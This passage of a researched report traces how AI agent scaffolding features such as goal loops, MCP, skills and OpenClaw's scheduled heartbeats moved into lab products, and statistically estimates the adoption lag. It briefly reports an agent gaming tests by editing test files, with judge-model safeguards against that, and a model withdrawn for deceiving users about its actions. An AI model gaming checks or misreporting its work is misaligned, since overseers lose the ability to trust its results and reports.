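| Claude Code `/goal`, May 2026 | About 10 | Same mechanism as the plugin |

Under the definition used here, the lag ends with the plugin's release, because Anthropic offered it to Claude Code's users. Readers who don't count optional add-ons would use the Codex date instead. Agents could run unattended long before Huntley's script. AutoGPT's continuous mode let an agent run without approval in March 2023, more than three years before either lab built in a command to keep going until the task was done.

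### Who decides that the work is finished

The versions of the loop differ most in how they stop. In Claude Code, a small, fast model reads the conversation after every turn and classifies the goal as met, not yet met or impossible. If the goal is not yet met, Claude gets the reason as guidance and starts another turn. The small model can't run commands or open files, so it relies on what has appeared in the conversation. Anthropic recommends goals that Claude's output can demonstrate, such as a clean test run.

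An agent can meet even a good test in the wrong way, such as by editing the test files when told to make all the tests pass. Anthropic advises users to state what must not change, for example that no other test file may be modified, and to add a limit such as 20 turns.

Nous Research went further with its open-source agent, Hermes. Its *Persistent Goals (/goal)* describes "quality gates", commands the user can add that must succeed before a judging model considers the goal. The agent therefore can't persuade the judge to overlook a failed test. Hermes pauses after 20 turns by default.

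| Version | Context window | Decides when to stop | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huntley's script | New each round | The user | None |
| Anthropic's plugin | Same session | The working model, with an agreed phrase | Rounds, if the user sets a number |
| Codex `/goal` | Same session | The working model | Tokens |
| Claude Code `/goal` | Same session | A separate small model | Turns or time, if the user includes them in the goal |
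| Hermes `/goal` | Same session | A separate model, after any gates pass | 20 turns |

Even with a goal set, the user still has to approve commands in Claude Code's manual mode, so an overnight run would wait at the first request. Anthropic therefore suggests combining goals with auto mode, which removes the need to approve most individual actions. Since `/goal` removes the need to prompt each turn, the two together allow hours of unattended work. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* likewise tells users to think of a goal as a background task that they "don't need to monitor".

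### Ideas from the labs

Nous Research credits the design of `/goal` in Hermes to Eric Traut of OpenAI's Codex team, and describes both the Hermes and Codex versions as forms of the Ralph loop. So the idea went from one programmer's blog to a lab product and then, with changes, to an open-source project.

Two of the most widely used parts of modern scaffolds started at Anthropic. It published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to outside services, as an open standard on 25 November 2024. Linking five agents to ten services could otherwise take 50 separate connectors. MCP reduces that to 15 pieces of software, with one client for each agent and one server for each service.

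An MCP server gives the scaffold a list of its tools, with a description and a schema for each. The scaffold shows the list to the model and forwards any tool calls to the server, which returns the results. ChatGPT plugins worked similarly in 2023, but only inside ChatGPT. Anthropic's desktop app supported MCP from the day the protocol was published, so the lag is zero. OpenAI adopted MCP in March 2025. In December 2025, Anthropic handed the protocol to a new foundation that it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block, under the non-profit Linux Foundation.

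Agent Skills spread between the labs even faster. In December 2025, less than two months after the launch, Willison found that both ChatGPT and Codex CLI were using skill folders in Anthropic's format. Anthropic published the format as an open standard on 18 December. By mid-2026, according to Osmani, both Codex and Claude Code had scheduled tasks, skills, connectors, sub-agents and `/goal`, under slightly different names. He writes that a year earlier, anyone who wanted a loop with these features had to write and maintain "a pile of bash".

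### The Claude Code leak and the Codex code

Anthropic also exposed the source code of its scaffold, Claude Code, by mistake. The version it released on 31 March 2026 included a source map, a file from which outsiders could recover the original code. They copied about half a million lines before Anthropic withdrew it. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging.

The leak let outsiders read the prompts, permission checks and memory system of Claude Code, a leading coding agent, but gave them no licence to reuse the code. It also exposed unfinished features, including an agent that would keep running in the background. These features, like Claude Code, existed inside Anthropic before any public preview.

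OpenAI deliberately made its scaffold open source, though reports disagree about when. The core of the program was public before 20 August 2026, the date given in Open Source For You's *OpenAI Open Sources Codex Harness Framework*. Zaninotto dates the first commit in its public repository to 16 April 2025, and Bolin was directing readers there in January 2026. In August, OpenAI mainly changed how it pitched the scaffold. On 14 August, Bonamy and Choi (2026), in *Codex as a platform*, invited other companies to build their own products on it.

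The sample application has a dashboard of delayed shipments. The user selects a shipment and asks the agent to compare ways to recover the lost time. A person must approve before the agent rebooks anything. In a pilot, Thrive Holdings and Crete used Codex on 7,000 tax returns and cut preparation time by about a third. The open code includes the agent loop, the command-line program and the tools for connecting them to other software, but OpenAI keeps its models and hosted services proprietary.

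The Chinese lab DeepSeek released a developer preview of an open-source scaffold the same month. InfoQ's *The Open-Sourcing of DeepSeek Harness Opens the Door to Modular, Unbundled AI* (2026) describes a small core to which developers add the other parts as plugins. A popular free scaffold can benefit companies that earn money from models, because every program built on it needs a model.

### Does open source still come first?

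Usable public versions of memory, skills, sub-agents and unattended loops all appeared before the labs' products. But only the Ralph loop fits the pattern of a hobbyist project that the labs then copied. MemGPT, Voyager, CAMEL and AutoGen came from universities and large companies, and there is little evidence that the product teams worked from them. The labs introduced MCP and the skill format, and open-source developers followed.

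The most popular open-source projects have changed too. In Zaninotto's survey, seven of the ten most-starred repositories are newer than Claude Code's, which dates from February 2025. At least one of them, Superpowers, is an add-on for Claude Code. Star counts reflect fashion, so the ranking doesn't show where the ideas came from. It does suggest that many developers now extend a lab's agent rather than build the whole loop themselves, as was necessary for AutoGPT and BabyAGI.

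In 2023, an observer could learn a lot about future products by following a few independent projects. By 2026, they would also have to follow the labs' public code, plugin marketplaces and products, because an idea could start in any of them. Anthropic's Ralph plugin was on an internal marketplace before a public one, and outsiders still can't see that internal stage.

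## November 2025 to December 2026: OpenClaw and the always-on assistants

By the end of 2025 a coding agent could work all night, but a person still had to open a terminal, set the goal and start the run. OpenClaw, an open-source program by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, turned the same kind of agent into an assistant that people could text from a phone. It could also run on a schedule, look for tasks and message the user first. Within a year of OpenClaw's first release, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all launched similar assistants.

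### What OpenClaw combined

Willison (2026) traced OpenClaw's names through its version history, which begins on 24 November 2025 with Warelay, a relay for WhatsApp. It became Clawdis in December, Clawdbot and then Moltbot in January, and OpenClaw on 30 January 2026. OpenClaw's *Changelog* (2025) lists the first release under 25 November. That version passed WhatsApp messages to a program on the user's computer and sent back the output as a reply. It had special support for Anthropic's Claude command-line tool, so OpenClaw was at first largely a way to text Claude Code.

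Steinberger built most of the rest over the next four weeks. In early December he replaced the Claude tool with another coding agent, Pi. A later copy of OpenClaw's *Changelog* (2025) describes the mid-December release, which centred on a background process called the gateway. The gateway runs all the time, holds the connections to messaging apps and passes messages to the agent. Direct chats from every app feed one continuing session, so a user can ask for something on WhatsApp and follow up on Telegram. The gateway also starts scheduled jobs, and the agent can run shell commands and operate its own copy of the Chrome browser.

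OpenClaw added skills on 21 December 2025, according to a copy of its *Changelog* (2025) saved under another of its names, Moltbot. The agent's standing instructions and notes are text files in a workspace folder, and the scaffold can add them to the prompt. A version still in preparation on 25 December let new Gmail messages wake the agent.

OpenClaw was harder to set up than a commercial app. Users had to type commands in a terminal and connect the models and messaging apps themselves. They also gave the agent wide access to a computer. The Information reported that some users bought a separate machine, such as a Mac Mini, to keep the agent away from their other devices.

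### One scheduled wake-up

OpenClaw's regular check is called a heartbeat. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* explains how it worked in spring 2026. Suppose a user wants the agent to look for urgent email every 30 minutes and to review the calendar every two hours, and has listed both checks in a file called `HEARTBEAT.md`. At 14:30 the following happens:

1. A timer in the gateway goes off, as it does every 30 minutes by default. If the agent is busy with something else, the gateway tries again later.
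2. The gateway reads the file. The calendar check ran at 14:00, so only the email check is due. If neither were due, the gateway would stop here without calling the model.
3. The gateway sends the model a standard prompt in the place where a user's message would normally go. It tells the model to follow the checklist, to leave old tasks from earlier chats alone, and to reply `HEARTBEAT_OK` if nothing needs attention.
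4. The model calls its email tool and finds a message from an airline. The user's flight now leaves an hour earlier.
5. The model writes a one-sentence warning. The user has turned on delivery to the last app they used, so the gateway sends it to Telegram.

At 15:00 there is no urgent email, so the model replies `HEARTBEAT_OK`, the gateway discards the reply, and the user sees nothing. The timer is ordinary code. The assistant seems proactive because the model decides each time whether to interrupt the user.

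These checks can use a lot of tokens, because each one is a full run of the agent. OpenClaw estimates that a check uses about 100,000 tokens if the model receives the whole conversation history, which comes to 4.8 million tokens a day at 48 checks. Starting each check in a fresh session reduces this to 2,000 to 5,000 tokens per check, or at most 240,000 a day.

The design has since become simpler. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, heartbeats are now ordinary scheduled jobs that the user can edit or delete. A new installation starts with one, called "Proactive check", which normally runs every 30 minutes.

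### Mass adoption and Steinberger's move to OpenAI

OpenClaw became famous in late January 2026. Steinberger announced its final name on 30 January in a post quoted in mjtsai's *OpenClaw (Formerly Moltbot)* (2026). By then, the project had over 100,000 GitHub stars and had drawn two million visitors in a single week. An earlier name, Clawdbot, had lasted only a few weeks. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic sent Steinberger a cease-and-desist letter because the name was too close to Claude.

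Interest lasted into the spring. The Information counted more than 400,000 downloads on one day in late March, close to the record of 500,000. Download counts include updates and automatic installations, so OpenClaw probably had far fewer users.

On 15 February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that Steinberger was joining the company. OpenAI also sponsored OpenClaw, but did not buy it. Steinberger wrote on his blog, steipete, that OpenClaw would move to a foundation and "stay open and independent". Altman's post, quoted by Mijares Torres (2026) in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*, also promised a foundation and continued support from OpenAI. Some reports nevertheless describe the move as an acquisition. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic eyes its own version of OpenClaw*, calls OpenClaw a platform "that OpenAI acquired".

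Steinberger wrote that OpenClaw could have become a large company, but that he had already spent 13 years building a company and did not want to do it again. He next wanted to build an agent that "even my mum can use". He had spent the previous week in San Francisco talking with the major labs and seeing unreleased research. According to The Decoder's *OpenClaw developer Peter Steinberger joins OpenAI to build AI agents*, Altman expected Steinberger's work to quickly become a core part of OpenAI's products.

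### The labs' releases

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 November 2025 | First OpenClaw code. On the same day, Anthropic adds scheduled tasks to Claude in Chrome |
| 12 January 2026 | Anthropic previews Cowork |
| Late January | OpenClaw passes 100,000 GitHub stars |
| 15 February | OpenAI announces that it has hired Steinberger |
| 25 February | Cowork gains scheduled tasks |
| 17 March | Anthropic previews Dispatch |
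| About 20 March | Anthropic previews Channels |
| 23 March | Claude can operate the user's own screen, in preview |
| Early April | Anthropic's subscriptions stop covering outside scaffolds |
| 9 April | Cowork becomes generally available |
| 7 July | Cowork starts to run on Anthropic's servers, in beta |
| 9 July | OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work |
| September | Meta promotes its Muse agent |
| 29 September | OpenAI launches Dots |
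| 21 October | Anthropic previews Claude Duet |
| 2 December | OpenAI opens Dots to its $20 plan |

Cowork adapts Claude Code for people who do not program. The user picks a folder, and Claude can read, edit and create files in it, for example to turn a pile of receipts into a spreadsheet. Cowork runs in a virtual machine and asks before taking significant actions. In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent*, Willison (2026) writes that he had long thought of Claude Code as a general agent "disguised as a developer tool" that needed a friendlier interface.

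At first, users had to start every Cowork task themselves. Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork* explains a later feature that lets users describe a task once and have Claude repeat it on a schedule and deliver the result, such as a weekly report. Anthropic's *Release notes* suggest that scheduled tasks initially ran only when the user's computer was on, since running them "with no device online" was new in July.

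Dispatch gave Cowork users one persistent conversation with the agent, available on both phone and desktop. They could send an instruction from their phone and have Claude carry it out on their computer at home. The preview of 23 March also let Claude use the mouse and open programs on that computer while the user was away.

Channels did something similar for Claude Code through outside messaging apps, starting with Telegram and Discord. The user creates a bot in the app and links it to a Claude Code session with a pairing code. A small server built on Anthropic's MCP passes messages in both directions. The session can wait in the background for hours until a message arrives. VentureBeat quoted users who thought Anthropic had made OpenClaw unnecessary, including one who wrote, "They've BUILT OpenClaw."

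Two weeks later, Anthropic stopped covering outside scaffolds such as OpenClaw under its flat-rate subscriptions. People could still connect Claude to them, but had to pay for that use separately. Cost is a plausible reason, since an agent that wakes 48 times a day can use Claude far more than someone who types every request.

### Muse, Dots and Duet

The assistants that Meta and OpenAI promoted in September were separate products with their own names, whereas Anthropic had so far added features to its existing products. Meta aimed Muse at consumers and made it free. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of reporting by Platformer, says Meta plans to fund it by taking a cut of transactions. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half, CNA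 reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

OpenAI described Dots as an always-on agent. According to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese edition of the launch page, each Dot has its own cloud computer, can connect to more than 4,000 apps and learns the user's preferences from feedback. The user can reach it through ChatGPT, Slack, Microsoft Teams, text messages or a voice call, although Capelouto (2026), in *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor*, reported that texting would come later. OpenAI says a Dot is at its best when it delivers finished work before the user thinks to ask for it.

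Platformer's Casey Newton had a Dot turn down a radio interview that clashed with his schedule and draft an email to a lawyer about a holiday policy. To help him fill in an insurance form, it found his lease, looked up city websites and checked budget documents. The tests were limited, but Dots impressed him more than the other assistants he had tried.

An assistant that works without supervision has to report honestly on what it did. The day before the launch, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had done. Dots runs on the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI considers much better aligned.

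At first, only people on more expensive plans could use Dots. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reported that Dots reached the $20 plan on 2 December, nine weeks after launch. Altman told reporters in September to expect a mass-market version "for billions of people someday".

Anthropic's own stand-alone assistant, Claude Duet, came last. It is an app in which Claude works as a proactive agent, and Anthropic opened it to Pro and Max subscribers as a research preview. *Anthropic introduces Claude Duet, a proactive AI agent for professionals* (Dotson, 2026) presents it as a tool for work, like Dots.

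### A separate lag for each feature

OpenClaw was a bundle, and its parts have very different histories. The lag is negative where a lab product came first.

| Feature | In OpenClaw | Early match in a lab product | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls a web browser | Mid-December 2025 | Operator, January 2025 | About −11 months |
| Keeps instructions and notes in text files | By 21 December 2025 | Claude Code, February 2025 | About −10 months |
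| Works on the user's files and runs commands | 25 November 2025 | Claude Code, February 2025 | About −9 months |
| Loads skills | 21 December 2025 | Agent Skills, October 2025 | About −2 months |
| Repeats a task at set times | Mid-December 2025 | Claude in Chrome, 24 November 2025 | −3 weeks or lower |
| Takes orders from an outside chat app and acts on the user's computer | 25 November 2025 | Channels, March 2026 | Just under 4 months |
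| Wakes itself and decides whether to contact the user | 27 November 2025 | Dots, September 2026 | About 10 months |
| Combines all of these | 21 December 2025 | Dots, September 2026 | About 9 months |

OpenClaw gave the agent few new abilities, and the labs were ahead on nearly everything the agent could do once it was running. OpenClaw's lead was in letting people use those abilities from anywhere and letting the agent start work without a new request.

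The last three figures are the least certain. Dispatch reached users three days before Channels, and Claude Code already had Remote Control, which let users steer a session from the Claude phone app. The lag would therefore be slightly shorter if it were measured to any form of remote access, rather than to access through WhatsApp or Telegram.

The lag for self-started checks depends mostly on how they are defined. ChatGPT had offered scheduled tasks since January 2025 and Pulse, a daily briefing prepared overnight, since September 2025, two months before OpenClaw existed. But Pulse delivered its briefing every day, whereas a heartbeat sends nothing unless the model finds something to report. From 25 February 2026, a Cowork user could have come fairly close to a heartbeat by scheduling a task with instructions like those in `HEARTBEAT.md`, which would make the lag three months. OpenClaw's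 later decision to turn heartbeats into ordinary scheduled jobs supports counting such a task. The lag is about seven months if the proactive features of ChatGPT Work are counted instead, and ten months if a lab had to sell the behaviour as the main point of a product.

The lag for the whole bundle has a similar range. In late March, The Information judged that Claude already had many of the features that had made OpenClaw a sensation, including computer control, messaging apps, memory and scheduled tasks. If that counts as a match, the lag was three months instead of nine.

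Most observers also had less warning than these figures suggest, because few people had heard of OpenClaw before late January. Someone who first noticed it on 30 January had under seven weeks until Dispatch and eight months until Dots.

### How much did the labs copy?

The evidence of copying is weakest for Cowork. Anthropic released it seven weeks after OpenClaw's first code, before the project was widely known. Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) says the company built the product because people had started using Claude Code for work other than programming, and that the two share the same foundations. Someone at Anthropic could have seen OpenClaw by then, since early versions ran on Anthropic's own tool. But at launch Cowork did not work through messaging apps or start tasks itself, which were OpenClaw's two distinctive features.

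Scheduled tasks also have a clear source inside Anthropic. The company added them to its browser extension the day Steinberger began coding OpenClaw, and to Cowork three months later. OpenClaw's popularity may have raised their priority, but no public evidence shows that it did.

Anthropic released Dispatch and Channels in the same week, about seven weeks after OpenClaw became famous, and both provide what OpenClaw was best known for. Jones wrote that Anthropic had "rushed" out Dispatch in response. Paul Smith, Anthropic's chief commercial officer, confirmed to her that customers wanted the company to make its own version of OpenClaw, and he mentioned features people had found useful, such as controlling agents on a desktop from a phone. This is good evidence that Anthropic's management knew about the demand OpenClaw had created. It does not establish that engineers worked from OpenClaw's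 code or design, and Channels uses Anthropic's own protocol.

Steinberger went further after the change to subscriptions in April, complaining that Anthropic had first copied popular features into its closed scaffold and then locked out open source. He knew OpenClaw better than anyone, but by then he worked for a competitor and had no inside view of Anthropic's plans. Anthropic's release notes do not mention OpenClaw, although the company had credited Geoffrey Huntley in its Ralph Wiggum plugin a few months earlier. Most likely, Anthropic already had most of the parts and connected them to messaging apps sooner because of OpenClaw's success.

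Commercial products also influenced OpenClaw. It began as an attachment to Claude Code, took one of its early names from Claude, and adopted skills two months after Anthropic launched them.

Hiring is the most probable route at OpenAI. Steinberger joined seven and a half months before Dots, long enough to have shaped it, and both he and Altman had said that he would work on personal agents. But OpenAI has not publicly credited him with Dots, and it had its own experience with Operator, ChatGPT agent and Pulse. It also had a commercial reason to act that autumn. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*, and other reporters covered the launch mainly as an answer to Meta. It is not known how Meta arrived at Muse. Start-ups were selling similar assistants by then, including Instinct, which also works through messages, so Meta had several examples besides OpenClaw to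 learn from.

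## Estimates of the lag

OpenClaw was ahead of the labs on some features and behind on others, and scaffolding techniques in general vary just as much. The table below covers 15 techniques that first became public between 2022 and 2025. In two cases, a lab product came out before the public code or at the same time. One technique, tree search over plans, has no clear lab product yet.

Each lag is the number of whole months from a project's first usable public version to the first preview of the closest matching lab product. The lags may be off by a month or two because some projects have only a rough start date, such as "spring 2024". Evidence that a project influenced a lab's product is strong if the lab credited the project, moderate if it consists of a hiring, an executive's remark or a second-hand account, and weak if it consists of little more than dates and resemblance.

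| Technique | First usable public version | First lab preview | General availability | Lag | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating a web browser | natbot, September 2022 | Computer use, October 2024 | August 2026 | 25 | Weak |
| Loop of reasoning and tool calls | ReAct, October 2022 | Function calling, June 2023 | June 2023 | 8 | Weak |
| Answering by running Python | PAL, November 2022 | Code Interpreter, March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 | Weak |
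| Criticising and revising its own work | Self-Refine, March 2023 | o1-preview, September 2024 | – | 18 | Weak |
| Sub-agents | CAMEL, March 2023 | Claude's Research feature, April 2025 | – | 25 | Weak |
| Library of skills | Voyager, May 2023 | Agent Skills, October 2025 | August 2026 | 29 | Weak |
| Tree search over plans | Tree of Thoughts, May 2023 | None clear | – | Over 42 | – |
| Writing research reports | GPT Researcher, mid-2023 | Gemini Deep Research, December 2024 | December 2024 | 18 | Weak |
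| Memory that the model manages | MemGPT, October 2023 | Anthropic's memory tool, September 2025 | February 2026 | 24 | Weak |
| Finding, editing and testing code | SWE-agent, spring 2024 | Claude Code, February 2025 | – | 11 | Moderate |
| Common protocol for tools | MCP, November 2024 | Claude's desktop app, November 2024 | – | 0 | Lab first |
| Ralph loop | Huntley's script, July 2025 | Anthropic's plugin, late 2025 | May 2026 (Codex) | 5 | Strong |
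| Taking orders from an outside chat app | OpenClaw, November 2025 | Channels, March 2026 | – | 4 | Moderate |
| Checks the agent starts itself | OpenClaw, November 2025 | Dots, September 2026 | September 2026 | 10 | Moderate |
| Repeating a task on a schedule | OpenClaw, December 2025 | Claude in Chrome, November 2025 | – | −1 | Lab first |

The median lag is 11 months. Tree search has not yet reached a product, but its lag is already the longest, so its final value will not change the median. Finished cases range from −1 to 29 months, and the middle half of the 15 cases lies between 4 and 25. No lag falls between 11 and 18 months, so a small change to the list of cases can shift the median by several months.

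In tree search, the model proposes several possible next steps, scores them, follows the most promising and goes back to another branch if it reaches a dead end. Researchers at Princeton and Google DeepMind published the method as Tree of Thoughts in May 2023. Anthropic's platform release notes from May 2024 to early September 2026 list no such feature. The nearest entries are a way to coordinate several agents and an "advisor", a stronger model that an agent can consult partway through a task. But a lab could be running a tree search inside a model's hidden reasoning, so this finding is provisional.

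The negative lag for scheduled tasks is also uncertain because OpenClaw may not have been the first open-source agent with a scheduler. An earlier one would shorten the labs' lead or reverse it. OpenClaw's other negative lags, such as the one for browser control, don't appear here because older open-source projects already had those features.

The coding agent's date has some independent support. Zaninotto dates the first commit of OpenHands, another open-source coding agent, to 13 March 2024 and the first commit of Claude Code's public repository to 22 February 2025. These dates are also about 11 months apart, although a first commit can come well before a usable program.

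### How much the median depends on the rules

Each row involves choices that a reasonable person could make differently. The next table changes one rule at a time.

| Change | Cases | Median lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 11 |
| Leave out the two lab-first cases | 13 | 18 |
| Date coding agents from AutoGPT instead of SWE-agent | 15 | 18 |
| Start from the first description | 15 | 18 |
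| Accept looser product matches | 15 | 6 |
| Keep only strong or moderate evidence of influence | 4 | 7.5 |
| Stop at general availability | 8 | 14 |

Dating coding agents from AutoGPT changes only one lag, from 11 months to 23, yet it raises the median by seven months.

Measuring the lag from a technique's first description, rather than from its first code, changes the estimate for four techniques. OpenAI's WebGPT paper of December 2021 anticipated three of them, and counting from that paper lengthens the lag to 18 months for function calling, 34 for browser control and 36 for research agents. The Ralph loop's lag becomes about seven months if Huntley first described it in May 2025, as Tessl reports. For most of the other techniques, the description and the code appeared at about the same time.

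Looser matches shorten the lag to under six months for ReAct if ChatGPT plugins count, to four months for MemGPT if ChatGPT's saved notes count, and to three months for self-started checks if scheduled tasks in Cowork count. A stricter match, proactive texts from Dots, would lengthen the lag for self-started checks from 10 months to 11. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* record that these texts began rolling out in beta to US Pro users on 28 October 2026.

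Only the Ralph loop has strong evidence of influence, and one case can't give a meaningful median. Adding the three cases with moderate evidence gives a median of seven and a half months. The shorter lag might mean that labs move faster when they copy, or it could equally reflect the period, since three of the four techniques date from the second half of 2025.

Eight techniques have a usable date for general availability. Their median lag is 14 months whether measured to preview or to general availability, because the two middle cases, Dots and Gemini Deep Research, had no separate preview. The average lag, however, rises from 15 months at preview to 21 at general availability, and the lag for browser control rises from 25 months to 47.

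The time Anthropic's features spent in beta varied widely, according to its release notes. Programmatic tool calling, which lets Claude call tools from inside code it has written, left beta after less than three months. Code execution took nine months, and computer use took 22. Features often left beta in batches, as code execution, web fetching, tool search and the memory tool did on 17 February 2026. The timing of general availability therefore partly reflects the company's release schedule.

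The product can also improve a lot in the meantime. Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use* describes a version that takes several actions per turn and can be used by American health companies with patient data. With the new version, one customer's longest insurance workflow fell from 32 minutes to 13. Someone estimating when businesses could rely on computer use has good reason to choose the later date.

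### Counting techniques that are still waiting

Techniques newer than tree search that frontier products have not yet adopted are harder to handle. If a technique has gone 14 months without adoption, its final lag could be 15 months or 40. Medical researchers have the same problem when patients leave a study before their outcome is known, and commonly use the Kaplan–Meier estimate (1958).

D'Arrigo, Leonardis and colleagues (2021), in *Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data*, set out the calculation. It moves through the waiting times in order and stops at each one where a technique reached a product. If *n* techniques were still waiting just before that point and *d* of them then reached a product, the share still waiting is multiplied by (*n* − *d*)/*n*:

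S(*t*) = ∏ (*n* − *d*)/*n*, over all such points up to time *t*

An unfinished case counts in *n* for as long as anyone has observed it and then drops out.

An analyst working with five rows of the table at the end of 2024 would have found that four techniques had reached a product. The fifth, memory that the model manages, had gone 14 months without reaching one.

| Months since public version | What happens | Waiting just before | Multiply by | Share still waiting |
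|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Code Interpreter | 5 | 4/5 | 80% |
| 8 | Function calling | 4 | 3/4 | 60% |
| 14 | Memory drops out, unfinished | 3 | – | 60% |
| 18 | o1-preview | 2 | 1/2 | 30% |
| 25 | Computer use | 1 | 0/1 | 0% |

The median lag is 18 months, the first point at which no more than half of the techniques have yet to reach a frontier product. Leaving memory out would have given a median of 13 months, and counting its lag as 14 months would have given 14. Anthropic released its memory tool the following September, 24 months after MemGPT. With all five lags known, the median is still 18 months.

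That agreement is partly luck. If the fifth row had been coding agents, whose lag was then about nine months and still growing, the estimate would also have been 18 months. But Claude Code came out two months later, and the true median of those five was 11 months. The method uses the available information better than the alternatives, but an estimate from five cases is still imprecise.

The Kaplan–Meier median for the full table is 18 months, excluding the two lab-first cases because the method requires a waiting time greater than zero. This matches the plain median of the other 13 cases because the only unfinished case is also the longest.

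D'Arrigo and colleagues list three assumptions behind the method. Unfinished cases must have the same prospects as the others still waiting, the exact dates must be available, and cases that enter early must have the same chances as those that enter late. The last assumption would fail here if labs have become faster at adopting techniques.

### Have lags become shorter?

The lag appears to have shortened. All six techniques in the table from 2024 and 2025 reached a lab product within 11 months, compared with only two of the nine from 2022 and 2023.

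Some of this difference would appear even if lags had not changed. By December 2026, a technique published in November 2025 can show a lag of at most 13 months, so one that will take two years has no measured lag yet. Suppose that, in every year, half of new techniques take 6 months to reach products and the other half take 24. Those published in early 2023 have all reached products by now, with an average lag of 15 months. Of those published in November 2025, only the faster half have, so the average measured lag is 6 months.

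An average delay calculated from recent cases is too low when the slowest cases haven't finished yet, a bias epidemiologists call right truncation. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park et al., 2024) gives an example from early 2020. The estimated average time from infection with COVID-19 to symptoms was 3.49 days without a correction and 4.69 days with one. The uncorrected figure would have supported a quarantine of 10 days instead of 14. In a fast-growing epidemic with long delays, the error can reach half the true average because so many of the cases are recent. Open-source agent projects have also multiplied quickly, so a list of recent adoptions is likely to understate the lag in the same way.

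A fairer test is to follow every technique for the same period and count how many reached a lab product. If that period is 12 months, only techniques public by early December 2025 qualify, which excludes OpenClaw's scheduler. MCP is also excluded because it started in a lab.

| First public version | Techniques | In a lab product within 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | 9 | 2 |
| 2024–2025 | 4 | 4 |

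The difference remains. If the period had no effect, all four recent techniques would be among the six fast ones only about 2% of the time. But this calculation assumes that the choice of cases did not depend on their outcomes, which is doubtful for the recent ones. Tree search is on the list because its absence from products is noticeable after three and a half years, whereas a technique from 2025 that no lab has adopted is hard to notice among thousands of obscure repositories. Adding only two such techniques would mean that four of the six recent ones were fast, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 12% of the time.

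The four recent cases aren't fully independent either, since two come from OpenClaw. The older group's score also depends on the matching rules. It rises to three out of nine if ChatGPT's saved notes count as a match for MemGPT.

Boysel (2026) writes in *Agentic AI Momentum Report* that projects which were experimental a year earlier "now underpin commercial products". This is consistent with a short lag, but the claim is about companies building on open-source code, and the report does not date the adoptions. Lags have probably shortened, though the table cannot show by how much.

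### Comparison with other estimates

Drew Breunig's *A Blue Ocean Turns Red in &lt;18 Months* divides the spread of an AI product into four stages: someone publishes a demo that attracts a lot of attention, open-source developers try variations, a fast-moving company releases a product, and large companies add their own versions. His main example is software that turns a plain-language question into a database query. Immanuel Trummer published an early version, CodexDB, in 2022. LangChain and others released components for this kind of software, and data companies such as Snowflake and Databricks later added the feature.

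Breunig's figure of less than 18 months is an informal judgement about nine kinds of product, not a calculation from a table of dates. Of the 15 techniques in the table above, eight took clearly less than 18 months, two took about 18, and five took longer.

His figure may still be right for the cases he has in mind. His cycle begins with a demo that "catches fire", as OpenClaw did, while Voyager and MemGPT were research projects that set off no comparable rush. He also chose only products that large companies had already copied, so his sample could not include an idea like tree search.

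Economists have studied imitation more systematically, mostly among manufacturers. For a study published in 1985, Edwin Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms on how quickly technical information reached their rivals. In a later review, Mansfield, in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, describes a study of 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery companies. Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, traced 46 major product innovations over a century. Each of these measures a different interval:

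| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mansfield, 100 firms | A firm decides to develop something | Rivals generally know of the decision | About 12–18 months |
| Mansfield, 48 products | The imitator begins research | The imitator's product goes on sale | On average, 0.70 of the time the original took |
| Agarwal and Gort, 46 innovations | The original product goes on sale | Competitors begin to enter | Almost 33 years around 1900; 3.4 years in 1967–86 |
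| Breunig, 9 kinds of product | A demo attracts attention | Large companies offer their own versions | Usually under 18 months |

The figure of 3.4 years is about 41 months, longer than any finished lag in the table of techniques. The real difference could be larger, because Agarwal and Gort count from when a product goes on sale, while the lag used here counts from the first usable code, which is often only a prototype. On the other hand, a firm can copy a software feature without building a factory. Agarwal and Gort attribute most of the decline since 1900 to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms. Public code is an extreme case, since a lab can read it the day it appears, whereas Mansfield's firms generally took about a year to learn in detail how a rival's new product worked.

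The ratio of 0.70 is harder to compare, because labs rarely reveal when they started work. Claude Code is one of the few cases with both dates, and it took at most five months to go from Cherny's first experiments to public preview. The ratio also varied widely around Mansfield's average. It was below 0.40 or above 1.00 for about half of the 48 products, and a ratio above 1.00 means that the imitator took longer than the original company.

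His 48 products raised the same statistical problems. No one had yet imitated 14 of them, so for those he used estimates from the companies that made them. For a related question, he used a fixed period, as in the 12-month comparison above. The period was four years, and he left out products that had been on the market for less time. Competitors had copied 60% of the successful patented products within four years. He also left out unsuccessful products, so the figure doesn't show how often companies copy new products in general.

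### What so small a sample can support

Small samples are common in this kind of research. An early paper by Mansfield on how new techniques spread between firms used 12 innovations in four industries. If the 15 techniques here were a random sample, the range from the fourth-shortest lag to the fourth-longest, 4 to 25 months, would have a 96% chance of containing the true median.

The sample isn't random, so even this wide range understates the uncertainty. People tend to remember a technique because it later became a product. OpenClaw accounts for three of the 15 rows. Anthropic made nine of the 14 matching products, OpenAI four, Google one and Meta none. Some of that imbalance may reflect how much Anthropic publishes about its releases. Outsiders could easily have missed an earlier preview at another lab, which would shorten the lag for that technique.

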